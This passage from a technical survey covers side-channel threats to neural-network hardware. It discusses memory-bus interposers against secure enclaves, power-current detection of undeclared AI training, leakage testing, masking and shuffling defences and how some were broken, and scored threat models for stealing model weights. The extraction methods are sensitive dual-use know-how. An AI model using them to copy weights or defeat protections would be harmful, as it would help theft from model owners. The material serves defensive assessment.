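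Encrypted memory may also leak weights directly. A timeline of enclave failures on Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing their encrypted form. AMD's latest processors hide the encrypted data from the operator's software, but Chuang and colleagues found that an interposer can still record it. They recovered signing keys this way but did not try to recover weights.

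### The chipmakers' replies and the dispute over scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. It did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It added that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks that redirect memory accesses, such as Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position a month later in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise called physical attacks out of scope and announced no plans for a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the encryption on existing chips with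 an update, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

The case for the chipmakers' position rests on the security of large data centres. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that relies on these enclaves, sets it out. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get an interposer past all of these, install it in a running server and retrieve the data, probably with the knowledge of several colleagues who might report it. The essay concludes that relying on the data centre for physical security is reasonable for most threat models. Confidential computing also still blocks much easier attacks, such as an administrator at a desk copying a customer's memory.

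Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe applications that use it to avoid relying on the operator, even though its design relies on the operator to guard the hardware. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and says the attack leaves no trace. This contradicts the essay only in part, since an attack that leaves no evidence on the server may still have human witnesses, although they offer less protection when management has ordered the work.

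Good physical security at one data centre also doesn't protect a customer who can't tell where the machine is. With TEE.fail, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home in about 15 minutes and sign false attestations for other machines. The danger is greatest for blockchain networks that let anyone add a server with a valid attestation, and the researchers tested their attacks against several of these. The danger is smaller for customers who rent directly from a large provider, though they must still trust the provider about the machine's location.

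Excluding physical attacks is defensible given what the hardware can do, but it means a customer goes too far in claiming that "the operator cannot read our data". Confidential computing is designed to stop the operator's software and remote administrators, but only the data centre's own controls stop a technician with access to the motherboard. If the stated adversary is the operator itself, or a government that can compel it, the adversary also commands those controls, so the threat model should include physical attacks.

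Work since the attacks has concentrated on proving where a server is, because new encryption would require new chips. *Mind the Gap* proposes an attestation with two roots of trust, one from the chipmaker and one from the data centre's operator. Intel has published a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the tools for it were not yet available. Microsoft's Azure already included its own signature in attestations, but Google's confidential virtual machines had no equivalent, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a home server and produce an attestation that looked the same. Proof of Cloud, run jointly by several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm who has a machine, which is slow because they must check each processor.

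All these schemes help a customer avoid an unknown machine in an attacker's possession. They do not protect against a dishonest operator who signs a true statement that it controls the server and then attaches an interposer.

### What a current sensor reveals about a GPU

Somebody who can reach a server but not its motherboard might still clamp a sensor around a power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, studied what an inspector could learn from such a sensor. The inspector would be checking compliance with a possible international agreement on AI, under which an operator might declare that its GPUs only answer users' requests and never train models. This reverses the usual roles, because the operator is the party hiding something and the outsider has a legitimate reason to measure leakage.

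Kimpson clamped a coil around the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The recordings covered training, idle time and inference with a small language model of 168 million parameters, as well as work unrelated to AI. Some training runs used one of five disguises, such as alternating with inference or running alongside it. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and trained a detector only on the declared work, which was inference and idle time. The detector flagged windows that differed from that work.

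Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised runs. In a continuous test on a separate day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The 99.9% figure is a little less reliable than the continuous test results, because most of those windows came from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method.

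An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during work unrelated to AI. It identifies the kind of work but does not recover weights, prompts or outputs. The sensor took about 200,000 samples a second, so on a GPU running at 1.5 GHz each sample covers roughly 7,500 clock cycles. The oscilloscope in Horvath and colleagues' close-range attacks sampled 100,000 times as fast.

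The detector also depends on reference recordings that contain only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. With a reference from a single session, it flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days. A technician spying on a customer would also need to know what the GPU was doing while recording a reference.

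An operator can get this information about a customer without a coil by reading the GPU's power use and activity through software. Kimpson cites Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who used such readings to recognise training with 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU, although accuracy fell to 43% for one disguised form of fine-tuning. Cloud customers should assume that the operator can tell when they are training a model and when they are serving one, and should treat this as a secret only if a competitor could profit from knowing it.

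The signal may even reach the meter for a whole building. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, from five minutes of readings taken twice a second. If the result holds for real data centres, an electricity supplier with a suitable meter could learn that a large training run is under way without entering the building. But other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector, and the researchers have not tested it on measurements from a real facility.

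## Testing for leakage and choosing defences

After deciding who might attack and what they must not learn, an assessor measures whether the system leaks that information. If the attacker would have a probe or antenna, the assessor usually starts with a statistical test on recorded traces. To test for leakage to an attacker on shared hardware, the assessor can run a spy program and measure how accurately it infers the protected information.

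### The leakage test for physical signals

Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), the standard leakage test, does not depend on any particular attack. The assessor records two groups of traces that differ only in the data the chip processes. In a common version, one group uses the same input every time and the other uses random inputs. If the signal doesn't depend on the data, both groups should have the same average at every moment of the trace. Welch's t-statistic compares the averages:

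t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average signal at one moment, s is its standard deviation and n is its number of traces. By convention, the device fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment.

Suppose the averages differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 1. With 10,000 traces per group, the denominator is √(2/10,000), or 0.0141, so t is 1.4 and the device passes. With 200,000 traces per group, the denominator shrinks to 0.00316, so t is 6.3 and the same device fails. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, it would typically reach the 4.5 threshold at about 101,000 traces per group in this example.

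A pass therefore holds only for the number of traces tested, and that number should come from the threat model. The BarraCUDA attack on a Jetson Nano used up to 20 million traces, so a pass at 10,000 would be weak evidence that a camera containing that board can resist the attack.

A fail shows that the signal depends on the data, but not that anyone can recover the weights. Horvath and colleagues' results at 25 cm are an example. If the two groups use different inputs, the chip may fail because of that difference, even if the weights leak nothing. To test for weight leakage, an assessor can keep the inputs the same and change the weights instead.

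Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Beyond TVLA* that the 4.5 threshold gives a false alarm about 6.8 times in a million at any one moment in a trace. They analysed 108,300 moments, so chance alone would produce an average of 0.7 false alarms per test. If a device fails at one isolated moment, the assessor should repeat the test and check whether the device fails at the same moment again. Mikulec, Breier and Hou also alternated between the two groups while recording, so that gradual changes such as warming equipment would affect both equally.

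The test also compares only averages, so it can miss leakage that changes a signal's spread or shape but not its average. Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of measurements. They set its threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, so the two tests are directly comparable.

ISO/IEC 17825:2024 is an international standard for tests of this kind, but it covers cryptographic modules. A company that reports a pass for a neural network should therefore state the number of traces, the data it varied and the test it used.

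### Observer tests for shared hardware

Another method that Mikulec and colleagues describe trains a neural network to tell the two groups of traces apart. The same idea suits shared hardware, where the practical question is how well a neighbour can guess. An observer test has five steps:

1. Run a spy program beside the real workload, at the level of sharing that customers will have, such as two MIG instances on one H100.
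2. Give the spy only the privileges, timers and counters listed in the threat model.
3. Run the workload with known secrets, such as short and long replies, and train the spy on the results.
4. Restart the workload, preferably on another machine, and have the spy guess new secrets.
5. Compare its score with chance.

As with the leakage test, the strength of the evidence depends on the amount of data. A spy that guesses at random whether a reply is short or long will be right about 50% of the time. Over 200 guesses, its score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so 55% could easily be luck. Over 2,000 guesses, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, and 55% is strong evidence of a leak. If short replies are much more common than long ones, a spy can score well by always guessing "short", so the assessor should calculate the accuracy for each type separately and average the two.

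A score near chance may only mean that the spy is badly written. To rule this out, the assessor can first test the spy on a workload that leaks strongly, such as a program that writes continuously to main memory. If the spy fails there, its failure on the real workload is not evidence of safety.

The amount of other activity on the machine can greatly change the result. Kim and colleagues' spy, for instance, became much less accurate when the background programs changed. An assessor should therefore test at both the quietest and the busiest hours. To test a defence, the assessor should retrain the spy with the defence switched on, because a real attacker would do the same.

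### Masking

Masking splits a secret value into random shares, so no single share reveals anything about it. Suppose a chip stores numbers from 0 to 255 and wraps around after 255, and the secret weight is 45. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as one share and stores 101 as the other, because 200 + 101 = 301, which wraps around to 45. On the next run the shares might be 17 and 28.

The chip can multiply each share by the input without combining the shares. With an input of 5, the products are 1,000 and 505, which wrap around to 232 and 249. Their sum, 481, wraps around to 225, which is 5 × 45. An attacker who predicts the leakage from 45 finds no match at any one moment, because the chip never handles that number.

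Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU's output depends on whether a sum is negative, which neither share reveals alone, so designers need special circuits. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reviews the overheads. One early design took twice as long as an unprotected network and needed 2.7 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic blocks. A later version that masked the entire network took 3.5 times as long and used 5.9 times the area.

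Masking usually fails when an attacker combines the leakage from several shares. For example, a chip might split a secret bit into two one-bit shares that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. If the chip handles both shares at once, they contain either no ones or two when the secret is 0, and exactly one when the secret is 1. The average number of ones is the same in both cases, so the chip passes a t-test that compares averages, but the spread of the signal reveals the secret. Using more shares makes the attack harder but adds overhead.

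Implementation mistakes can also undo masking. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) cites work on cryptographic software in which incomplete or poorly randomised masking leaked exploitable information in a single trace. Puškáč and colleagues report that other researchers broke a masked neural-network design through power leakage caused by heat.

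### Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes values, but not the values themselves. If a neuron adds up 784 products in a random order, a particular product appears at a particular moment in only one run in 784. For an attacker who watches that moment, the correlation falls by a factor of 784 and the number of traces needed grows by 784², or about 615,000. If the attacker instead adds up the signal from all 784 moments, the number of traces grows by a factor of only about 784, because the total always includes the product but also includes the noise from every moment.

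The weak point in shuffling is often the program that chooses the order. The Fisher–Yates algorithm, the usual way to shuffle a list, includes a step that divides a random number and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) traces the leak to this step, because the power drawn by the division can reveal the numbers involved. An attacker can then work out the order, rearrange the pieces of each trace and proceed as if there were no shuffling. *BlackJack* moves the shuffling into a dedicated circuit, which can't be added to existing chips.

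Puškáč and colleagues fixed the problem in software by masking the vulnerable step. Their fix took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one of 1,000. It stopped their correlation attack on a small network.

Mikulec and colleagues then tested a network with this kind of protected shuffling. In one experiment with 25,000 traces per group, it passed the standard t-test at every moment but failed the Anderson–Darling test at three. Although the network had passed the t-test, multiplying the signals at two of those three moments let them recover a weight's exponent, which gives its size to within a factor of two. They did not recover the exact weight, and they assumed the attacker already knew that it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which left only 14 possible exponents.

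### Pruning operations at random

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) protects the first layer by randomly skipping some of its multiplications. An image-recognition network can usually tolerate a few missing pixels. Skipping them shifts all the later operations in time, and the attacker no longer knows which products are in the running sum. If the chip skips each pixel half the time, the attacker needs 4 times as many traces to recover the first weight, 16 times as many for the second and 1,024 times as many for the fifth. The defence covers only the first layer because an attacker needs that layer's outputs before attacking the next.

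To preserve accuracy, MACPruning always processes the most important pixels. On three networks that classify colour photographs, it increased running time by 0.6% to 2.2% and reduced accuracy by 1.7% to 2.9% of its original value. By comparison, Ding and colleagues cite an 18% increase in running time for shuffling and a 127% increase in processor cycles for masking.

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke this defence less than a year later. Processing an important pixel, processing an unimportant one and skipping one each leave a pattern of a different length in the trace. The researchers used these patterns to cut out the unimportant operations and line up the rest. With fewer than 50,000 traces, they recovered 24 of the 25 important weights they targeted, compared with 3 using standard correlation analysis. Ding and colleagues had not released their code,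 so Casalino and colleagues attacked their own implementation of the defence.

Even if the code were rewritten so that both kinds of processed pixel looked alike, an attacker who could still recognise a skipped operation could find the important pixels by noting which ones the chip never skips. An unimportant pixel with a 50% chance of being skipped has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being processed in 20 consecutive runs. Never skipping the important pixels preserves accuracy, but it also lets the attacker work out which weights to target.

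### Shielding and tamper detection

A manufacturer can also try to keep the signal inside the product. Mohammadi and colleagues list metal enclosures and absorbing materials that block EM emission, and filters that smooth power draw. These barely slow the network, but they add cost and bulk. They work best against an attacker who has to stay outside the case, such as a visitor to a kiosk. An attacker who buys the device can remove the shield. A shield that covers only the processor also may not stop an attack like BarraCUDA.

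Tamper detection is meant to stop the buyer from opening the case. A switch or a mesh of fine wires detects the intrusion, and the device erases the key that decrypts its weights. The sensor needs a battery to work while the device is off. An attacker may learn to bypass it by studying a spare unit, and a false alarm can disable an honest customer's device. Tamper detection also doesn't protect against emissions that escape through a closed case.

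### *No TPU Left Behind*: protecting a chip that cannot change

Google's Edge TPU can't run most of these defences because it supports only a fixed set of operations, with no "if" instructions. *No TPU Left Behind* moves the protection into training. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks one version of each at random every time it runs the network. Three layers with two versions each give eight combinations.

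During training, the developer also picks versions at random so that every combination works. An extra term in the training objective pushes the versions' weights apart. To select a version without a conditional branch, the chip multiplies that version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, it has to compute every version and discard all but one, which is slow.

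Switching versions makes the signal vary more from run to run. The difference between the two groups' averages stays about the same, but the denominator of the t-statistic grows, so the score falls. The paper derives the bound

t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

where V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between any two of them, and K, A and B are constants for a given device and number of traces. Adding versions soon stops helping, because (V − 1)/V rises only from 0.5 for two versions to 0.875 for eight. Moving the versions further apart helps more. The paper describes security as improving quadratically while the overhead grows linearly with the number of versions, but the quadratic term is the distance, not the number of versions.

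The researchers measured the results on a real Edge TPU:

| Network | Versions | Peak t, first layer | Peak t, later layers | Running time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer digit reader | 2 | 155 to 152 | 312 to 101 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Small photo classifier | 2 | Down 10% | Down 48% to 93% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | Down 71% | Down 49% to 77% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

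Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points in any configuration. The slowdown is more serious. EfficientNet's running time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, which would reduce a camera's processing rate from 51 pictures a second to 16.

A score of 101 is still far above the detection threshold of 4.5. It came from 100,000 traces, and since scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, about 200 would be enough to detect the leak. Detecting it in the unprotected layer would take about 20. The leak in that layer is therefore still detectable with the defence in place, but detecting it takes roughly ten times as many traces.

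The best result came from eight versions of the digit reader with their weights pushed much further apart. Most of the second layer scored below 4.5, although its peak was slightly higher. The first layer peaked at 42, but this experiment used only 20,000 traces. With 100,000, the first layer would probably score about 94, so the reduction from the unprotected score of 155 is closer to 40% than to the 73% calculated from the published scores.

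The paper attributes the first layer's high scores to leakage from the inputs, which the defence does not protect, so it would do little to keep a camera's pictures private. The experiments measured leakage scores but did not include an attempt to recover weights from a protected model. An attacker who could tell from a trace which version of a layer was running could sort the traces and attack one version at a time. One version of each layer is enough for a working copy, so with two versions the attacker would only have to collect twice as many traces.

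### Separating customers in a cloud

The most direct cloud defence is to give each customer a whole machine. No other customer then shares its caches, memory controllers or scheduler, but this costs much more for a small service. It may cost nothing extra for the largest language models, which Jain and colleagues note typically fill whole servers anyway. Renting a whole GPU is cheaper but leaves main memory shared, so an operator also needs to separate memory controllers. Isolation also fails if the customer runs untrusted code on its private machine.

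Cache partitioning gives each customer a separate part of the cache, as MIG does. This loses some performance because a busy customer cannot use a neighbour's idle portion. Partitioning typically fails when customers still share something the designers did not divide, such as the memory barriers that Gu and colleagues used to attack MIG. An alternative is to keep changing which addresses go to which part of the cache, which Mohammadi and colleagues list as a defence against both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload. But Flush+Reload checks whether a shared piece of data is in the cache, not where it is, so the provider should also stop customers from sharing memory.

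Providers can also restrict the measurement tools available to an attacker. Blocking performance counters takes little effort, but an attacker may find an unrestricted counter, install an older driver or use a timer instead. Making the timer less precise gives limited protection because an attacker can average many readings. For example, if a victim delays the attacker's memory reads by 80 nanoseconds and the provider rounds the timer to the nearest microsecond, about 8% of readings will move up to the next microsecond, so the average still rises by 80 nanoseconds. Programs can also build their own clock by counting in a loop.

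The provider can use the same counters to look for attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues describe detectors that learn what normal cache activity looks like and raise an alarm when it changes. Such a detector would probably miss Kim and colleagues' spy, whose loop doesn't use memory.

With fixed-shape execution, the victim does the same amount of work whatever the secret. A language-model service might process every reply as if it had 512 tokens, and an early-exit network might always run all its layers. Padding replies of 50, 200 and 400 tokens to 512 each increases the total work from 650 tokens to 1,536. Rounding them up to 128, 256 and 512 instead reduces the total to 896, but reveals the range each reply's length falls in. The defence fails if an attacker can distinguish padding from real work, or if the service sends the reply as soon as the real part ends.

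### What CloakLM protects

CloakLM (Jain et al., June 2026) addresses a different threat, an attacker who obtains a raw copy of GPU memory or records data travelling between the CPU and GPU. This attacker gets the weights themselves, so the attack is not a side channel in the usual sense. The attacker only has to work out how the weights fit together, which is normally easy because serving software stores each layer in one continuous block, in order.

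CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages. Inference still works because the GPU keeps a map of where each page is. CloakLM also fills the connection between CPU and GPU with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

To test this, Jain and colleagues copied GPU memory and tried different arrangements until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Those 64 megabytes fill only 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders. CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of replies, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the time needed to load a model.

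The test may underestimate a more skilled attacker. Each page still contains about a million readable weights if each weight takes two bytes. If the victim has fine-tuned a public model, most pages will closely resemble the original's, so an attacker could match them one by one instead of trying every order. Jain and colleagues did not test this. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible. With the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, which is still short for a model that stays in memory for weeks.

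CloakLM also assumes that the attacker has not compromised the server's operating system or drivers, because anyone who controls those can read the map. It excludes cache, timing and power side channels, so it doesn't defend against the spy programs that identify models or measure replies on shared GPUs. Its results for data recorded between the CPU and GPU are weaker evidence than its memory test, because the experiment simulated the recording in software and rebuilt only a small classifier.

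### Why defences do not transfer

A defence against a probe usually doesn't protect against a co-tenant, and vice versa. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix with 784 rows and 300 columns. Masking splits every weight in two, so the chip multiplies by two matrices of random-looking numbers. Both matrices have the original dimensions, so a co-tenant who counts blocks in the cache can still recover the layer's size. Moving the model to a dedicated server would stop the co-tenant, but the chip would draw the same current for the same multiplications, and a technician's probe would detect it.

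| Defence | Against a probe | Against a co-tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides values unless the attacker combines shares | Leaves layer sizes visible |
| Shuffling | Makes traces harder to line up | Leaves the number of operations visible |
| Several versions of each layer | Weakens weight leakage | Leaves layer sizes visible |
| Shielding and tamper detection | Make the signal harder to reach | No effect |
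| Whole machine | No effect | Removes the shared hardware |
| Cache partitioning | No effect | Protects only the caches it divides |
| Restricted counters and timers | No effect | Make measurement harder |
| Fixed-shape execution | Hides the amount of work, not the values | Hides the amount of work |

Fixed-shape execution is a partial exception because reply length affects both power draw and the use of shared hardware, but this defence does not hide the weights from a probe.

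A defence can create a new leak when a developer moves it to different hardware. *No TPU Left Behind* suggests that its method would run faster on chips that can choose a version directly, instead of computing with all of them. On a CPU that several customers share, the program would then read only the chosen version's weights from memory, and a co-tenant watching the cache might see which version that was. If the co-tenant were working with someone who had a probe, the two could sort the probe's traces by version and undo much of the protection.

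## Three worked threat models

Every defence adds expense or slows the system, so an assessor needs to know which attack would take the least effort before choosing one. Certification laboratories already use a points system to estimate the effort needed to attack a smartcard. An assessor can use the same system for neural networks, though it fits them imperfectly.

### Rating effort in points

The rules are in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The EU's certification scheme has its own edition, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which follows the same version. Assessors split an attack into two phases, identification and exploitation, then score each and add the points. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation means repeating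 it on another unit of the product, using instructions written in the first phase.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, a day 1/3, a week 2/4, a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
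| Access (units needed) | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard, up to €10,000, 1/2; specialised, up to €200,000, 3/4; bespoke 5/6 |
| Units with a known secret, for practice | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

A higher total is better for the defender. A product with 15 points or fewer gets no rating. It resists attackers with "Basic" potential at 16 to 20 points, "Enhanced-Basic" at 21 to 24, "Moderate" at 25 to 30, and "High" at 31 or more. If an attack would take too long to be useful, assessors call it "not practical" and rate the product High against that attack, whatever the other factors. The Joint Interpretation Library suggests a general limit of three to five years.

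Each smartcard normally has its own key, so a thief has to repeat the attack on every card, but all cameras of one model contain the same weights. The rules give no exploitation points for a shared secret, because the attacker already has it at the end of the first phase. A neural network can therefore score about half as much as a smartcard against an equally difficult attack.

The points also barely reflect the amount of computation, which is the main obstacle to copying a large network. The rules count hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, the same category as a good oscilloscope, and only the highest category used in an attack earns points. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, 1,000 computers would reach the three-year limit at about 260 million weights and the five-year limit at about 440 million. Time adds at most 6 points to the identification phase below that range,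 but above it the attack is not practical and the rating jumps to High.

Another difference is that an owner can cancel a stolen key. The Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of an online system that deactivates a lost card's keys within days, which makes a week-long attack useless. A stolen network keeps working, so the time limit should depend on how long the model will be worth copying.

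The system also has no factor for co-location, because "access" counts the units an attacker must obtain. For a cloud, the assessor has to count the search for the victim's machine as elapsed time. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, outlines a separate method designed for software attacks. For a camera, the closest fit may be the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products such as smart meters.

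### Where the attacker stands, according to CVSS

Security teams usually describe software flaws with version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS. One of its entries, the attack vector, has four values:

- Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the attacker must be on the same local network or within range of a connection such as Bluetooth.
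- Local: the attacker reads, writes or runs something on the system itself.
- Physical: the attacker must touch or manipulate the device.

Severity ratings rise with the attacker's distance from the device, on the assumption that more people can carry out a remote attack. This reasoning suits flaws that attackers must exploit one victim at a time. But every unit of a mass-produced camera can hold the same weights, so a single buyer with a probe can extract them from one unit and publish them.

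The CVSS Attack Vector metric has no suitable value for an attacker with an antenna a metre from a graphics card. The attack isn't Physical, because the attacker doesn't touch the card, and it isn't Adjacent, because it doesn't use a communication protocol. The metric also assigns the same value, Local, to a cloud co-tenant renting the machine from another continent and to someone sitting at the keyboard.

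CVSS also rates attack complexity, but this covers only the security mechanisms an attacker must get around. FIRST excludes the time and number of attempts, so needing 20 million traces does not raise the rating. Co-location counts under "attack requirements", which record whether success depends on how the victim has deployed the system. The attack vector is therefore a useful label for the attacker's position, but the points system gives a better estimate of effort.

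### Cheaper ways to steal a model

A threat model should centre on a side channel only if the attacker has no easier route. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and then scored 38 routes to a model's weights for five classes of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Scores run from 1, meaning up to a 20% chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

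| Route | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Crime syndicates or insiders | Leading state agencies, standard operation | Leading state agencies, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery or a cooperative employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Training a copy on the model's outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

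Side channels have the lowest or joint-lowest score in every column. The scores assume a victim with only basic security, and success means progress towards the weights, not necessarily a complete theft. RAND reports that the experts disagreed widely about side channels. The study also concerns frontier models whose weights fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a camera's neural network, which may be small enough to email.

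RAND's scores for distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its outputs, now look low. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reports that the advisory describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. It also describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, so limiting each account's queries may not be enough.

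Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its weights, and the copy may be worse than the original. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argues that such copies may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation. But the allegations show that companies with large budgets consider outputs worth copying, which requires no access to the hardware.

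The easiest way to learn a secret architecture may be through conversation with employees. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to techniques and design knowledge. The experts consulted for the report rated human routes, such as careless remarks by employees, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A company that protects its layer sizes against cache attacks should also check what its engineers say at conferences.

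### The capability sheet for three deployments

The three deployments below are invented. The sheet describes the strongest side-channel attacker that each owner decided to consider.

| Capability | A: camera | B: language model in a shared cluster | C: hospital model on a rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or possession | Owns the camera and can open it | None | None |
| Code on shared hardware | None | A container on the same GPU and processor | A virtual machine using another GPU in the same server |
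| Privileges | Not needed | Ordinary user | Administrator of their own virtual machine only |
| Counters or power sensors | Uses a probe instead | None, only a timer | None, only a timer |
| Known or chosen inputs | Feeds in known pictures in place of the image sensor's | Can send prompts as a customer | None |
| Reference device | A development board with the same module | A rented GPU running public models | A similar rented server |
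| Knowledge of the architecture | Obtained before the attack on the weights | A shortlist of public models | The likely model family |
| Repeated observations | Up to 20 million runs | Many requests, but usually one chance at each | One chance at each reply |
| Time and equipment | Over a month, an EM bench and 1,000 rented computers | Weeks to prepare, then a day, with a rented container | Over a month to prepare, then weeks, with a rented GPU |

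The sums below add the scores for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, in that order. The practice-unit factor is zero throughout because the attackers can buy or rent suitable hardware. The scores are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably differ by a few points.

### Deployment A: a camera sold to the public

The camera runs a proprietary vision network on a Jetson-class module. The secret is the network's five million weights, which take up 10 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. The most plausible attacker is a competitor who wants the camera's accuracy without paying for the training. Another possible attacker wants a close copy of the network to design images that fool the camera.

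The manufacturer encrypts the storage, keeps the key inside the processor and lets the camera run only signed software. The main side channel is then electromagnetic (EM) emission measured close to the chip, as in BarraCUDA. At that attack's rate, analysing five million weights would take 500,000 computer-hours, or three weeks on 1,000 computers. Collecting and aligning the traces would add about 12 days, so the attack would take just over a month even if everything works.

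| Route | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM probe | 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Training a copy on the camera's answers | 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reading the storage, if it is not encrypted | 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 4 |

A score of 13 is too low for a rating, even though nobody has yet copied a complete network this way. The score is low because all the cameras share the same weights. If each camera had different weights, exploitation would add 8 points for time, 2 for a proficient operator and 4 for equipment, bringing the total to 27, which is rated Moderate. The 13 is provisional because BarraCUDA recovered only two early layers in this number format, and deeper layers might be much harder to recover.

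Training a copy takes less effort. The buyer shows the camera many pictures, records its outputs and uses them as training labels. Yan and colleagues assumed that training an image-recognition network takes two days of GPU time, far less than 500,000 computer-hours. The copy would have different weights and make some different mistakes, but a competitor may not care. The probe is therefore the main threat only if the attacker needs a closer copy.

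The most important assumption is that the encryption works. If it doesn't, the attacker can read the file in an afternoon without using the probe. Masking, shuffling and shielding wouldn't help, because they protect the calculation, not the stored file. The assessor should also check whether the camera holds decrypted weights in a separate memory chip, where an attacker might record them without measuring EM emission.

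The manufacturer chooses encrypted storage, signed software and closed debugging ports. The camera reports plain alerts instead of detailed confidence scores, which makes each alert less useful for training a copy of the model but doesn't prevent copying. The manufacturer decides against masking because it would slow the camera down.

This threat model deliberately excludes a company or state that would pay for an EM bench and 1,000 computers to get the exact weights. It also excludes a passer-by with an antenna, since the long-distance experiments in *Kraken* detected leakage but did not recover a model. The first exclusion needs regular review, because an attack ten times as efficient would need only 100 computers.

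### Deployment B: a language model in a shared cluster

An insurance company has fine-tuned a public language model to answer questions about claims. The model runs in a container on a cluster that several companies share, and their programs take turns on the same GPU. The main secret is what customers write about their accidents and illnesses, followed by the fine-tuned weights. The plausible attackers are another company on the cluster and an intruder who has taken over a container there.

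An attacker on the shared GPU might adapt Kim and colleagues' timing attack to identify which public model the insurer started from. Even if the attack succeeded, it would not reveal the customers' text or the fine-tuned weights.

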